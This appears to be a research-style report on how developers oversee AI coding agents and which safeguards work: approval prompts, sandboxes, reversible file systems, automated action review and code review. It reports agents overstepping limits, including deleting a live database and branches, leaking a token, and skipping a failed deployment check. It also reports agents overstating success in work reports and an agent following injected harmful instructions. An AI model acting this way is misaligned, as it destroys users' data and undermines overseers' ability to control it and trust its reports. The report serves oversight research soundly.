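People who have used an agent for longer switch the prompts off more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers Claude Code users who had signed up since September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent do everything without approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. Over roughly the same range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent also rose, from 5% to about 9% (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops).

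Anthropic concludes that users supervise differently as they gain experience. Beginners approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run, watch what it does and step in when something goes wrong. Similarly, 57% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. In this view, rules that require a person to approve every action would slow people down without making them much safer.

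The less comforting explanation is that experienced users have stopped checking for dangerous actions and now check only whether the agent is doing the job they wanted. In Wu and colleagues' survey, the most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or had changed more than the developer asked for (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. Risky commands are rarer than misunderstandings, so people would stop them less often even if they watched for both equally well. But a rising number of interruptions could consist entirely of developers correcting work that wasn't what they wanted.

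Anthropic's two averages don't settle the matter because they don't show whether the same sessions had both automatic approval and interruptions. The invented interruption rates below show opposite patterns that produce the same averages. They assume that sessions with automatic approval account for the same share of all turns as of all sessions.

| | Sessions with prompts | Sessions without prompts | Average |
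|---|---|---|---|
| **If users monitor instead of approving** | | | |
| New users (80% with prompts) | 1% | 21% | 5% |
| Experienced users (60% with prompts) | 1% | 21% | 9% |
| **If users stop supervising** | | | |
| New users (80% with prompts) | 6.25% | 0% | 5% |
| Experienced users (60% with prompts) | 15% | 0% | 9% |

In the upper half, developers who switch off the prompts interrupt often. In the lower half, they never interrupt, and the whole increase comes from people who kept the prompts on. The truth is very likely between these extremes, and Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing the interruption rate for sessions without prompts.

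Experience may not be the cause of either trend. People who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, and they may have been more willing to trust it from the start. They may also give it harder tasks, which go wrong more often. Since every user at that time started with the prompts on, anyone who changed the setting could only reduce the number of prompts. Anthropic mentions this as a partial explanation.

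Interruptions also depend on how good the agent is. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff probably intervened less because a better agent needs less correction, rather than because they had become less watchful. Similarly, an increase in interruptions doesn't prove that users have become more watchful.

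Developers who read approval prompts carefully lose more protection by switching them off. If everyone caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, switching off the prompts would let through about 14 more of every 100. Tom approves everything within two seconds, so he would lose almost no protection. Mara reads her prompts and might have caught most of the dangerous commands, so she would lose a lot of protection and would have to monitor very well to make up for it.

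Monitoring can replace approval only for actions that a person can undo. If an agent rewrites the wrong file, the developer can notice ten minutes later and restore the old version from the project's history. Anthropic used a language model to estimate that only 0.8% of the agent actions on its public programming interface were irreversible, such as an email to a customer. The model had limited context, and the actions came from many kinds of agent, but the estimate suggests that monitoring is enough for the great majority of actions.

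For the others, an interruption has to come before the action takes effect. An agent can empty a small database in less than a second, and nobody reads and reacts that fast. The developer also may not be watching. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes, and few developers will have followed every command for that long. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed said it is impossible to see what each agent is doing when several work at once.

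The available evidence fits a mixture, in which experienced developers keep a fairly close watch on where the work is going and a poor one on individual commands. It is indirect evidence, though, and four measurements would be more conclusive:

- how often developers interrupt in sessions without prompts, and whether this rises as the same person gains experience
- what they were reacting to when they interrupted, a danger or a matter of taste
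- whether the interruption came before the action had taken effect
- how many planted dangers they stop, or notice afterwards, with the prompts off

The last would be the most useful, because it would measure how often developers catch dangerous commands by monitoring the agent. A company could ask its developers to agree in advance to occasional harmless tests, much as many companies send their staff fake phishing emails. At a random moment, the agent's display would show a dangerous command that would not run. The company would record whether the developer stopped it, how many seconds that took and, if they didn't stop it, whether they mentioned it by the end of the day. Half of the developers, chosen at random, would instead get the same command as an approval prompt.

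Anthropic's explanation would be right for reversible actions if the developers who only watched noticed as many dangers as those with prompts, and noticed them soon enough to undo the damage. If they mostly noticed nothing, their interruptions would be evidence that they care about the result, but not that they are supervising the agent's steps.

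## Tracing these habits to hazards

Most code that developers accept unread works, and most commands they approve unread are harmless, so skipping a check usually does no harm. It does harm only when there is a problem that no later check catches. Evidence that developers skip checks therefore doesn't prove that harm results, and researchers have much more evidence of skipped checks than of resulting harm.

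### Faulty and insecure code

Developers who judge an agent's work by running it can miss security flaws, because many of these flaws leave the feature working. In one example from SWE-chat, an agent wrote a Python program that builds a system command by pasting in text from outside the program. The program works with ordinary text, but an attacker could supply text that contains a second command, such as one that deletes the user's files, and the program would run that too.

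To count such flaws, Baumann and colleagues ran a scanner called Semgrep on each project before and after every commit. They counted the warnings that appeared or disappeared in the files the commit changed.

| Coding mode | Warnings introduced per 1,000 added lines | Warnings fixed per 1,000 added lines |
|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Collaborative | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Vibe coding | 0.47 | 0.08 |

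Vibe-coded commits introduced almost four times as many warnings per line as human-only ones. Collaborative commits also contain plenty of agent-written code, but they did about as well as human-only ones once fixes are subtracted (0.07 against 0.08). Flaws seem to be more common when the agent writes everything, as one would expect if people who write part of a change also look at the rest.

The scanner, Semgrep, can't confirm that explanation. It matches code against known patterns, and two patterns produced 46% of the warnings. The more common one (33%) concerns projects whose automated build fetches outside code by a label that the code's owner could later point to different code. This is a real weakness, but it stays in many projects for years. Semgrep also can't find a fault that depends on what the program is supposed to do, so it would have raised no warning about the online shop's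 sales report.

Differences in the amount of code in each mode also complicate the comparison. The rate for all commits was 0.13, barely above the human-only rate. If that figure pools all the lines, vibe-coded commits contained at most about 6% of them, even though vibe coding made up 41% of sessions. Human-only commits probably contained most of the lines. Very large commits often include copied libraries or generated files, which may trigger few warnings per line, so part of the fourfold gap could come from the type of code rather than from who checked it.

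Studies that observe developers give better evidence for the causal path. Bappy and colleagues concluded that AI assistants lead developers to think about security when reviewing code rather than when writing it. Their participants trusted security-critical code about as much as routine boilerplate. If a developer leaves security to the review and then skims the review, nobody has thought about security. Bappy and colleagues also cite a controlled study by Perry and colleagues, in which developers with an early AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe it was secure. Today's models write far better code, so the size of that effect may have changed substantially.

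None of these studies traced a flaw from an unread commit to a security breach. Vibe-coded projects gain 0.47 warnings per 1,000 lines, or about one every 2,100 lines, and many of these warnings will never matter.

### Deleted data and leaked secrets

An agent can do harm before there is any code to review, if it has access to something valuable and nobody stops the command. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents and described several of them when it introduced auto mode:

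| What the agent did | What happened to the check |
|---|---|
| Deleted branches (parallel versions of the code) on a shared server after misreading an instruction | Not stated |
| Uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster | Not stated |
| Tried to change the structure of a live database | Not stated |
| Picked the job with the most similar name when a user said "cancel my job", and tried to delete it | Not stated |
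| Retried a deployment that had failed an automatic pre-check, with an option that skips the check | The check worked, but the agent could switch it off |

Anthropic attributes incidents like these to over-eagerness, in which the model pursues the user's goal by steps the user wouldn't have approved. The log is good evidence that agents attempt dangerous actions in ordinary work. It does little to show that engineers let these actions through by approving them carelessly, because in most cases Anthropic doesn't say whether the engineer saw a prompt, approved one or had turned them off. Prompts did stop some actions, since the 52 real over-eager actions Anthropic collected for testing came partly from sessions in which an employee had refused the action.

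In the best-known public case of a missing check, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported in July 2025 that an agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database, although he had told it to change nothing. His instruction was the only safeguard, and nothing in the software enforced it. Replit's chief executive acknowledged the deletion and said the company was separating development databases from live ones.

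In some of the reports of damaged files collected in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the check failed because the developer had switched on automatic approval or because the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files. Reading prompts more carefully would have helped little in either case.

How often this happens is much less clear, because neither Anthropic's log nor a collection of complaints records how many sessions went well. Tang and colleagues found 16,118 episodes in which developers objected to what an agent had done, and 90.5% of these wasted effort and reduced trust rather than doing irreversible damage to a system. They also found unauthorised destructive commands, including changes to cloud infrastructure that put users' data at risk. The severity ratings came from a language model and matched experts' ratings only 64% of the time, and the study would have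 missed any deletion that nobody noticed or mentioned in the chat. Serious damage is probably rare per session, but a single session could be enough for a shop to lose its orders.

### More code than people can review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized business software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. Pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

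The total rose even more, to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Assuming that the shares and the totals refer to the same months, the change looks like this:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
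|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person, with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by a person, without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed still grew ninefold.

The share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) fell slightly. If those reviews had been keeping out a lot of bad code, the company should soon have been undoing many more changes. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written pull request. These results count against the simplest version of the fear, that less human review quickly leads to broken software.

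Reverts catch only some faults, though. Somebody has to notice the problem, trace it to a change and decide to undo that change rather than repair it. The shop's missing afternoon orders would meet none of these three conditions. Nobody would notice until an accountant compared the totals, and a developer would then edit one line rather than bring back the old bug. A security flaw causes no revert until someone finds it, and code that is merely hard to maintain may never cause one. Reverting a change can also get harder over time, because later changes build on it.

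He and colleagues' figure for bug fixes deserves more attention than the reverts. As developers used more AI, their bug-fix pull requests grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all their pull requests. Developers may have been introducing more faults and repairing them with new changes, or AI may have made it easier to clear a backlog of old bugs. The researchers had no records linking fixes to the causes of the bugs, and they classified pull requests by their titles, which AI tools write more uniformly than people do.

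The company's reviewers still scrutinized AI-written code. Pull requests labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as other changes of the same size by the same author in the same month, and they drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. The thinning of review affected all code. These results come from one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools and a public target, where the pressure on reviewers may have been unusually high.

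*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the idea that using AI for review removes the difficulty with the volume of code to review, though in principle it could. The direction of cause is uncertain, since teams may turn to AI review because they are already overloaded. AI review also gives people more to read, since 89% of respondents said they check whether AI comments on the pull requests they review are valid.

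### Developers who can't explain their code

A developer who merges code without studying it still has a working program. But the lost understanding weakens all the other checks, because people need to understand the code to find out why it broke or to judge a change that an agent proposes.

In the Bangladeshi survey, 93.1% agreed that AI had solved a problem for them that they then did not understand. One respondent told Latif and colleagues about code from their first month that AI had mostly written. The code worked, but in code review the respondent couldn't explain why it was structured that way and had to go back and learn it. In that case, the review caught the problem. The 93.1% includes everyone who has had this happen even once, so it is evidence that the experience is common, but it doesn't measure how much of a typical system its developers can't explain.

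Experiments give firmer evidence. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 52 developers had to learn an unfamiliar programming library, with or without AI. According to Anthropic's summary of the trial, those with AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a person needs most when checking an agent's code. The AI group finished in about 23 minutes, compared with 25 for the other group, a difference that could easily be chance.

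People may even forget code they have just submitted. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85% of students who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own program straight afterwards, compared with 48% of those who had used AI. Two days later, 4% of the first group and 41% of the second couldn't recall any line. Some of the difference may come from time spent with the code rather than from who wrote it, because the students without AI had spent 11.4 minutes on one of the tasks, compared with 5.9 minutes for those with AI. Outside a laboratory, people who use AI also tend to spend less time on the code, since they use it to save time.

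Balepur and colleagues connect the loss to particular habits. Among the students who worked with an agent, those who accepted its edits automatically or pasted in ready-made text as prompts understood their code less well. Students with stronger programming backgrounds understood more. The researchers didn't assign these habits at random, so a lack of interest may explain both the habits and the weaker understanding. But it can't explain why the agent group as a whole scored lower than the chatbot group, because students were assigned to those groups at random. The agent group was also worse at extending its code after the researchers controlled for the quality of the first version.

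AI doesn't always reduce learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with access to AI did better on a later test than those without, and part of the gain was still there a week later. AI access also made students more likely to break the rules during the first test, but by most of the study's measures, a gain remained after excluding the students who did. That test covered what students had learned and didn't check whether they understood a program they had submitted.

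How people use the tool probably explains much of the disagreement. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved immediate performance but harmed later performance without it, mainly among those who asked for solutions rather than hints. It also points out that participants in Shen and Tamkin's trial chose how to use AI. Those who asked for explanations and kept their understanding might have learned the most anyway.

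Agents can also help people regain their understanding of code. In SWE-chat, 18.2% of prompts were aimed at understanding existing code, the most common specific purpose. Programmers have also always maintained code they didn't write, often after its author had left. The experiments show well enough that delegating code reduces what people know about it in the short term, but they didn't follow anyone long enough to show whether a team with agent-written code takes longer to repair a failure than a team that inherited its code from a stranger.

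### Reports that claim too much

When an agent finishes a task, it usually writes a summary of what it changed and tested. A developer who left it running for an hour may read the summary instead of the diff, and another agent that takes over the work may have little other information. Their check of the work then depends on whether the summary is accurate.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from randomly sampled SWE-chat sessions with records of what the agents had done, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the reports (37%). In a separate set of 339 unfaithful claims that agents admitted to after users challenged them, 69.3% overstated how well the task had succeeded.

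In one case, a user's program failed because its database had no tables. The agent added code to create them and reported that this ensured the tables would exist. The user restarted the program and got the same errors. The new code skipped every instruction for creating a table, because each one began with a comment. The agent had changed the code, so a glance at the diff would have supported its report, and the problem showed up only when the program was run.

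Yang and colleagues' 37% includes both false reports and reports that claimed more than the agent's records could support. "The export now works for all customers" would count if the agent had tested only one customer, even if the export did work for all of them. This is a reasonable standard for deciding whether to rely on a report, but many of the unsupported claims may have been true.

A stricter definition gives a much lower figure. Baumann and colleagues note that a team at Transluce, an AI research organisation, found agents overselling their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. The two studies used different definitions and units, so neither figure refutes the other, but the twentyfold gap makes 37% unsafe to quote as the rate at which agents lie about their work.

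Tang and colleagues found that agents had misreported their own work in 22.6% of the episodes in which developers objected to something. Over time, developers objected less often, but a growing share of their objections involved misreporting. As agents make fewer obvious mistakes, developers may have less reason to check the agents' reports, and a larger share of the remaining problems may be in those reports.

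Settling a false or unsupported claim took modest effort once a user challenged it, on average 4.3 further user messages and 12.7 minutes of agent time. The 12.7 minutes exclude the gaps before the user's next message, when a developer might be reading or testing the code. Both averages also cover only claims that somebody caught, so they don't show what happens after a developer believes a wrong report, which matters more for this hazard.

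An accurate report can also mislead. The shop's agent could have truthfully written "I changed the date filter and added a test, and all tests pass". Checking that report against the agent's records would not have revealed the missing orders.

### Plans built on a believed speed-up

A company may base its schedule on its developers' estimates of how much time AI saves them. The developers in METR's early-2025 study believed AI had cut their time by 20%. A company using that estimate would schedule 80 hours for a job that takes 100 hours without AI. At the measured slowdown of 19%, the job would take 119 hours, 39 hours (49%) more than planned.

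Newer tools make a slowdown less likely, but a job still overruns if developers overestimate how much the tools speed them up. The table applies METR's other results to the same job. The last row assumes that developers who think they are three times as fast, the median answer in METR's 2026 survey, are really twice as fast.

| Case | Planned hours | Actual hours | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| First METR trial | 80 | 119 | 49% |
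| Second experiment, new developers (−4%) | 80 | 96 | 20% |
| Second experiment, returning developers (−18%) | 80 | 82 | 3% |
| Believed three times as fast, really twice | 33 | 50 | 50% |

In the last case AI has halved the work, and the project is still as late as in the first.

A planner can go wrong just as badly by using an average from elsewhere in the company. In the firm that He and colleagues studied, starting to use AI was associated with 44% more pull requests in projects created since 2022, but only 12% more in older projects, an increase that could be due to chance. If pull requests are a fair measure of work, a manager who applied the 44% figure to an older project would plan 69 hours for a job that takes 100 hours without AI, when the 12% figure implies 89.

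A late project becomes a hazard if the developers make up the time by checking less. Suppose the last 18 of the 119 hours are for review and final tests. When the planned 80 hours run out, the developers still have 21 hours of building to do and haven't begun those checks. They can deliver late, drop features or shorten the checks. Customers notice a late delivery or missing features at once, but it may be months before anyone notices that the checks were shortened.

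The arithmetic is certain, but the harm to checking is a plausible inference. No study cited here has followed a project from an optimistic estimate through to a skipped review. At the company He and colleagues studied, code review became less thorough while the chosen measure of success looked excellent. This shows that a target can hide a decline in review, but those developers really were producing more. Managers can also revise a plan after the first late task, and software projects ran late long before AI.

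### Safety arguments that count on human review

Companies sometimes have to argue to a customer, a regulator or their own board that a system is safe enough to use. They often list several safeguards, which may include having a person review every change. If people don't review every change, the company is overstating its protection, and it may also rely on that review when deciding that it can do without another safeguard.

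Suppose agents produce 1,000 faulty changes and automated tests stop 800 of them. The argument depends on a person reviewing all of the other 200. If reviewers catch half of the faulty changes they review, which is an invented rate, 100 get through. If people review only 68% of changes, as at He and colleagues' company in 2026, they catch 68 and 132 get through. If only the reviews with a comment (21% of changes) are careful enough to catch anything, reviewers catch 21 and 179 get through. Even a catch rate of one half may be too high, because faults that pass the tests tend to look right.

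This matters particularly to AI developers because they use AI to write the code they use to build and test further AI systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, a similar share to early 2024. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that did show signs of AI use, and it was below 30% for those from people who run fleets of agents.

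The gap between AI-written and other pull requests disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, so a small number of very productive people probably account for it. The people who run fleets of agents already had a low review rate, about 50%, in early 2024, before these agents were in use. Some of them may always have worked on projects where nobody else checks the code. Public code may also be a poor guide to how the same companies treat the private code of their most important systems.

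A count of reviews may also overstate human oversight, since some human comments only give the agent instructions. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* therefore warns against treating review activity as a measure of human oversight. A safety argument that cites an accurate count could still be wrong about how much protection the reviews provide.

None of these studies documents an accident that resulted from a mistaken safety argument of this kind. The hazard is still worth taking seriously because the argument assumes that developers always review AI-written code carefully, which is false in most of the places where researchers have looked.

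### How good the evidence is for each hazard

The ratings below separate evidence that the check fails from evidence that harm follows.

| Hazard | What gets through | Evidence that the check fails | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty or insecure code | Flaws that leave the feature working | Moderate: surveys and small observational studies | Moderate: more scanner warnings in vibe-coded commits, but the projects and the kind of code may differ |
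| Deleted data and leaked secrets | Commands that take effect at once | Strong that people miss or skip prompts, weak on their part in particular incidents | Strong that it happens, weak on how often |
| More code than people can review | Changes that no person has read | Strong, though the best data come from one company | Weak: no rise in the share of reverts, which miss many faults |
| Developers who can't explain their code | Faults that nobody on the team can diagnose | Strong for short tasks, from randomised experiments | Weak: no measured effect on repairs or failures in real systems |
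| Reports that claim too much | Unfinished or untested work | Moderate: many reports contain unsupported claims, but the rate depends heavily on the definition | Weak to moderate: a known cost when users object, an unknown one when they don't |
| Plans built on a believed speed-up | Work whose final checks the team cut short | Moderate that estimates are too optimistic | Weak: the overrun is arithmetic, and the cut in checking is conjecture |
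| Safety arguments that count on human review | Risks that the argument treats as covered | Moderate: many changes get no human review, though private code may differ | None found |

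## Choosing safeguards and testing that they work

A safeguard that depends on a developer's attention is weakest when the developer is tired or in a hurry. A company should therefore start with safeguards that work even if nobody is watching, and save people's attention for the decisions that need it.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

If an agent has no way to connect to the live database, it can't empty it, even if someone carelessly approves a request. The online shop could give its agent a separate database of made-up orders and keep the live database's password off the computer where the agent runs. A sandbox similarly limits the agent's access to files and the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes Claude Code's sandbox, which lets the agent read files and change those in its workspace but blocks network access by default.

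Limits also reduce the number of permission prompts, because the agent can act within those limits without asking. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports 84% fewer prompts in the company's own use.

Limits on what an agent can access can work when other checks fail. In an exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code harmful instructions, and the agent carried them out in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only restrictions on the agent's file access and network connections would have worked.

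The main drawback of limits is that they interfere with legitimate work, such as running tests that need files outside the sandbox. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes how some tools then offer to rerun the command without the sandbox, which brings the prompts back and leads some people to turn the sandbox off. One user turned off Cursor's deletion protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Isolation can also hide the agent from a company's security software. Anthropic's customers found this with Cowork, which ran in a virtual machine (a simulated computer). They can retrieve its logs afterwards, but the logs don't let them monitor it live.

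A sandbox doesn't protect what is inside it. In the reports of file damage and leaks, 42% of cases involved harm outside the project, so confining agents to the project folder would not have helped in the other 58%.

In Wu and colleagues' survey of agent users, 53% restricted what their agents could access. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in how much freedom agents had, compared with 2% for the type of work. If a company lets its developers set the limits, those limits will therefore probably reflect personal habit more than risk.

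### Making actions reversible

An agent has to change the project's files to be useful, so it will sometimes damage them. Of the reports where the outcome was known, 40% involved permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to undo. Version history can restore only the files it tracks, and developers often leave out large data files and files that contain passwords.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* proposes YoloFS, a system that holds all of an agent's file changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. It also saves a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what changed. Its developers gave Claude Code 11 routine jobs in which a command also did hidden damage, such as deleting source files. Without YoloFS, the damage went through in ten of them. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, it mistook the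 damage for a normal part of the job, but the user could still have rejected the changes.

On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code succeeded about as often with YoloFS's protection as without it, and needed fewer answers from the user, an average of 0.4 per task compared with 0.9.

An independent test by Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, had less favourable results. They ran YoloFS with a different model on 102 tasks with hidden damage. The agent undid something in 66 of them, but 35.3% of all tasks still ended in harm. The test seems to have measured only the agent's own corrections, without the final human review that YoloFS is designed for. It is therefore good evidence against relying on an agent to notice its own damage, but weak evidence about whether a person would notice it.

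Secrets leaked in 17% of the reported cases. Once someone else has a password, the company can't undo the leak and can only replace the password, so limits on access are the better safeguard for secrets. Backups and snapshots suit data that the agent has to change.

### Automated review of actions

Automated review replaces the person at the approval prompt with a language model. In Claude Code's auto mode, reading files and editing the project's own files need no review. Most other actions go to a model that makes a quick decision, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged.

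In March 2026, Anthropic reported that this check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The quick decision alone missed fewer (6.6%) but blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the full check had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

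Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who run agents without any approval, but arguably a step back for those who carefully review every action. Tom would gain a lot from it, while Mara might lose some protection.

In August, Anthropic reported that the check had blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands shown to its human testers, while the testers had caught 13.6% of them. The check's performance didn't decline in longer sessions. The drop in its miss rate from 17% in March to 11% in August doesn't show that the check improved, because the August commands were clearly dangerous, while the March actions included subtler cases of overreach.

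Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and judged whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the manual approval sessions.

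That difference is encouraging, but it depends on which sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose there were equally many sessions of each type, and ten of each contained serious harm. If the systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though auto mode had prevented no harm. Users also chose their own mode, and they may have used manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the number of harmful sessions per thousand sessions of each type, counting both flagged and unflagged sessions.

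Blocked actions alone are poor evidence that a check is useful, because the check may be blocking harmless actions. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a blocked action, and takes this as a sign that the check is useful. But a check that wrongly blocks 0.4% of ordinary actions would interrupt about 10% of 26-action sessions, even if none of the actions were dangerous.

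OpenAI's Codex has a similar check, which reviews only actions that would leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280, and the check approved 713 of the other 720. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. In a separate test, the check refused 90.3% of artificial examples of overreach. OpenAI's documentation for the feature, *Auto-review*, warns that the check does not guarantee security and should complement a well-designed sandbox.

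These are all the companies' own figures. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of the permission checks in Claude Code, Codex and the open-source agent Qwen Code. The test used 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). The three checks approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have authorised.

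The tasks were deliberately ambiguous. One request was to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The agent was supposed to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't include that limit. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that wasn't in the request or anything else the agent had read, so a careful person with the same information would have had to guess too.

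Yang, Zhou and colleagues then added the missing rule to each request and had the checks judge the same actions again:

| Product | Overreaching actions approved: original request | With the rule stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | With the rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

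When the agents repeated all 128 tasks with the rules stated, none attempted anything out of bounds. Stating the limits in the request, or in the project's permanent instructions, is one of the easiest safeguards to add. It will probably work less well in practice, because the researchers took their rules from the correct answers, while a developer may forget a rule or get it wrong.

Automated checks can also take a command's effects into account. Wu, Chen and colleagues built Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, shows a reviewing model what changed, and then keeps or discards the result. In 102 tasks where the command's text didn't reveal the damage, harm occurred in 7.8% with Caper and 62.7% with auto mode. Caper blocked only 1.0% of otherwise identical commands that were harmless. The test ran auto mode with other companies' models, so it doesn't measure how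 well Anthropic's product works, but it is better evidence that a check should look at what a command does. Caper added about half a second to each command it allowed. It also has to keep the network off, because it can't undo anything sent outside the copy.

### How much a second check adds

A company might keep human approval as well as the automated check, so that a dangerous command runs only if both let it through. If the two made their mistakes independently, the automated check would miss 11.0% of the commands in Anthropic's August test, people would miss 86.4% of those, and the share stopped would be:

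1 − (0.110 × 0.864) = 90.5%

Anthropic's figures show what the two checks would really have stopped:

| | People refused | People approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People caught only 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that the automated check missed. They would have been expected to catch 13.6% if their misses were independent of the check's, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The same commands probably looked harmless to both people and the model. Together, people and the automated check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%.

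The difference is small here because the human reviewers caught so few dangerous commands. It would be larger with better reviewers. Suppose they catch half of all dangerous commands but only a fifth of those that the automated check misses. If the two checks missed commands independently, together they would stop 94.5% of dangerous commands, but in this case they would stop only 91.2%. A safety argument that multiplies the two miss rates would therefore estimate that 55 in 1,000 dangerous commands get through, when the correct number is 88.

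A company should test its human reviewers on faults that the automated check has missed, because reviewers add protection only by catching those faults. A second check will probably also be more useful if it uses different information from the first, such as the shop's payment records.

Anthropic's testers answered prompts that no automated check had filtered first. With such a check, people would see far fewer prompts. They might read those more carefully, or they might assume that any prompt that got through was safe. The test can't show which is more likely.

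### Asking people fewer questions

Even with auto mode as the default, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes customers who still review some actions themselves. An engineer at Gusto checks each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they are posted. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so their examples show that the arrangement is workable but not that it is safe.

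Developers seem to want prompts in similar places. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check when instructions were ambiguous.

The planning stage is a good time to ask for the developer's approval, because plans are easy to change and people reject them far more often than permission requests. The developer can also state limits at this stage that the request left out. If the shop's agent plans to empty and refill a test database, the developer can reply that it may touch only the database named "reports-test". The automated check can then apply that rule to every later command.

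Waiting for someone to approve a plan delays the agent, which matters most for work that people want to leave running overnight. The plan can also contain the same misunderstanding as the code. For example, Mara could approve "include orders on or before 31 March" without thinking of the time of day. The agent may also depart from the plan later, so approving it doesn't replace checking the agent's actions. Anthropic hasn't reported how many faults people catch in plans.

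Prompts might also work better if they showed a command's effects. When Wu, Chen and colleagues gave their reviewing model only the conversation and the command, it blocked 61.8% of the harmless commands, compared with 1.0% when it had a report of the effects. People may benefit too, since "this will delete 4,212 orders" is easier to judge than a line of code, but Wu and colleagues list this as a hypothesis for future research.

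### Smaller changes, tests and diffs

Reading code depends more on attention than the other safeguards do, but it can find faults that they can't. A sandbox would not have stopped the shop's agent from writing the wrong date filter, because the agent was allowed to write that code.

Smaller changes should be easier to read. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 55% of respondents found it difficult to review changes that were large or covered many files, and 50% agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. These answers are a good reason to ask agents for smaller changes, but they don't measure how many more faults people would find.

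Splitting a forty-file pull request into eight leaves the same amount of code to review and requires eight approvals instead of one. If reviewers respond to these as they do to repeated permission prompts, the company may gain little. The split is most useful when each part makes sense alone and the reviewer can check the risky part, such as a change to payments, before the routine ones.

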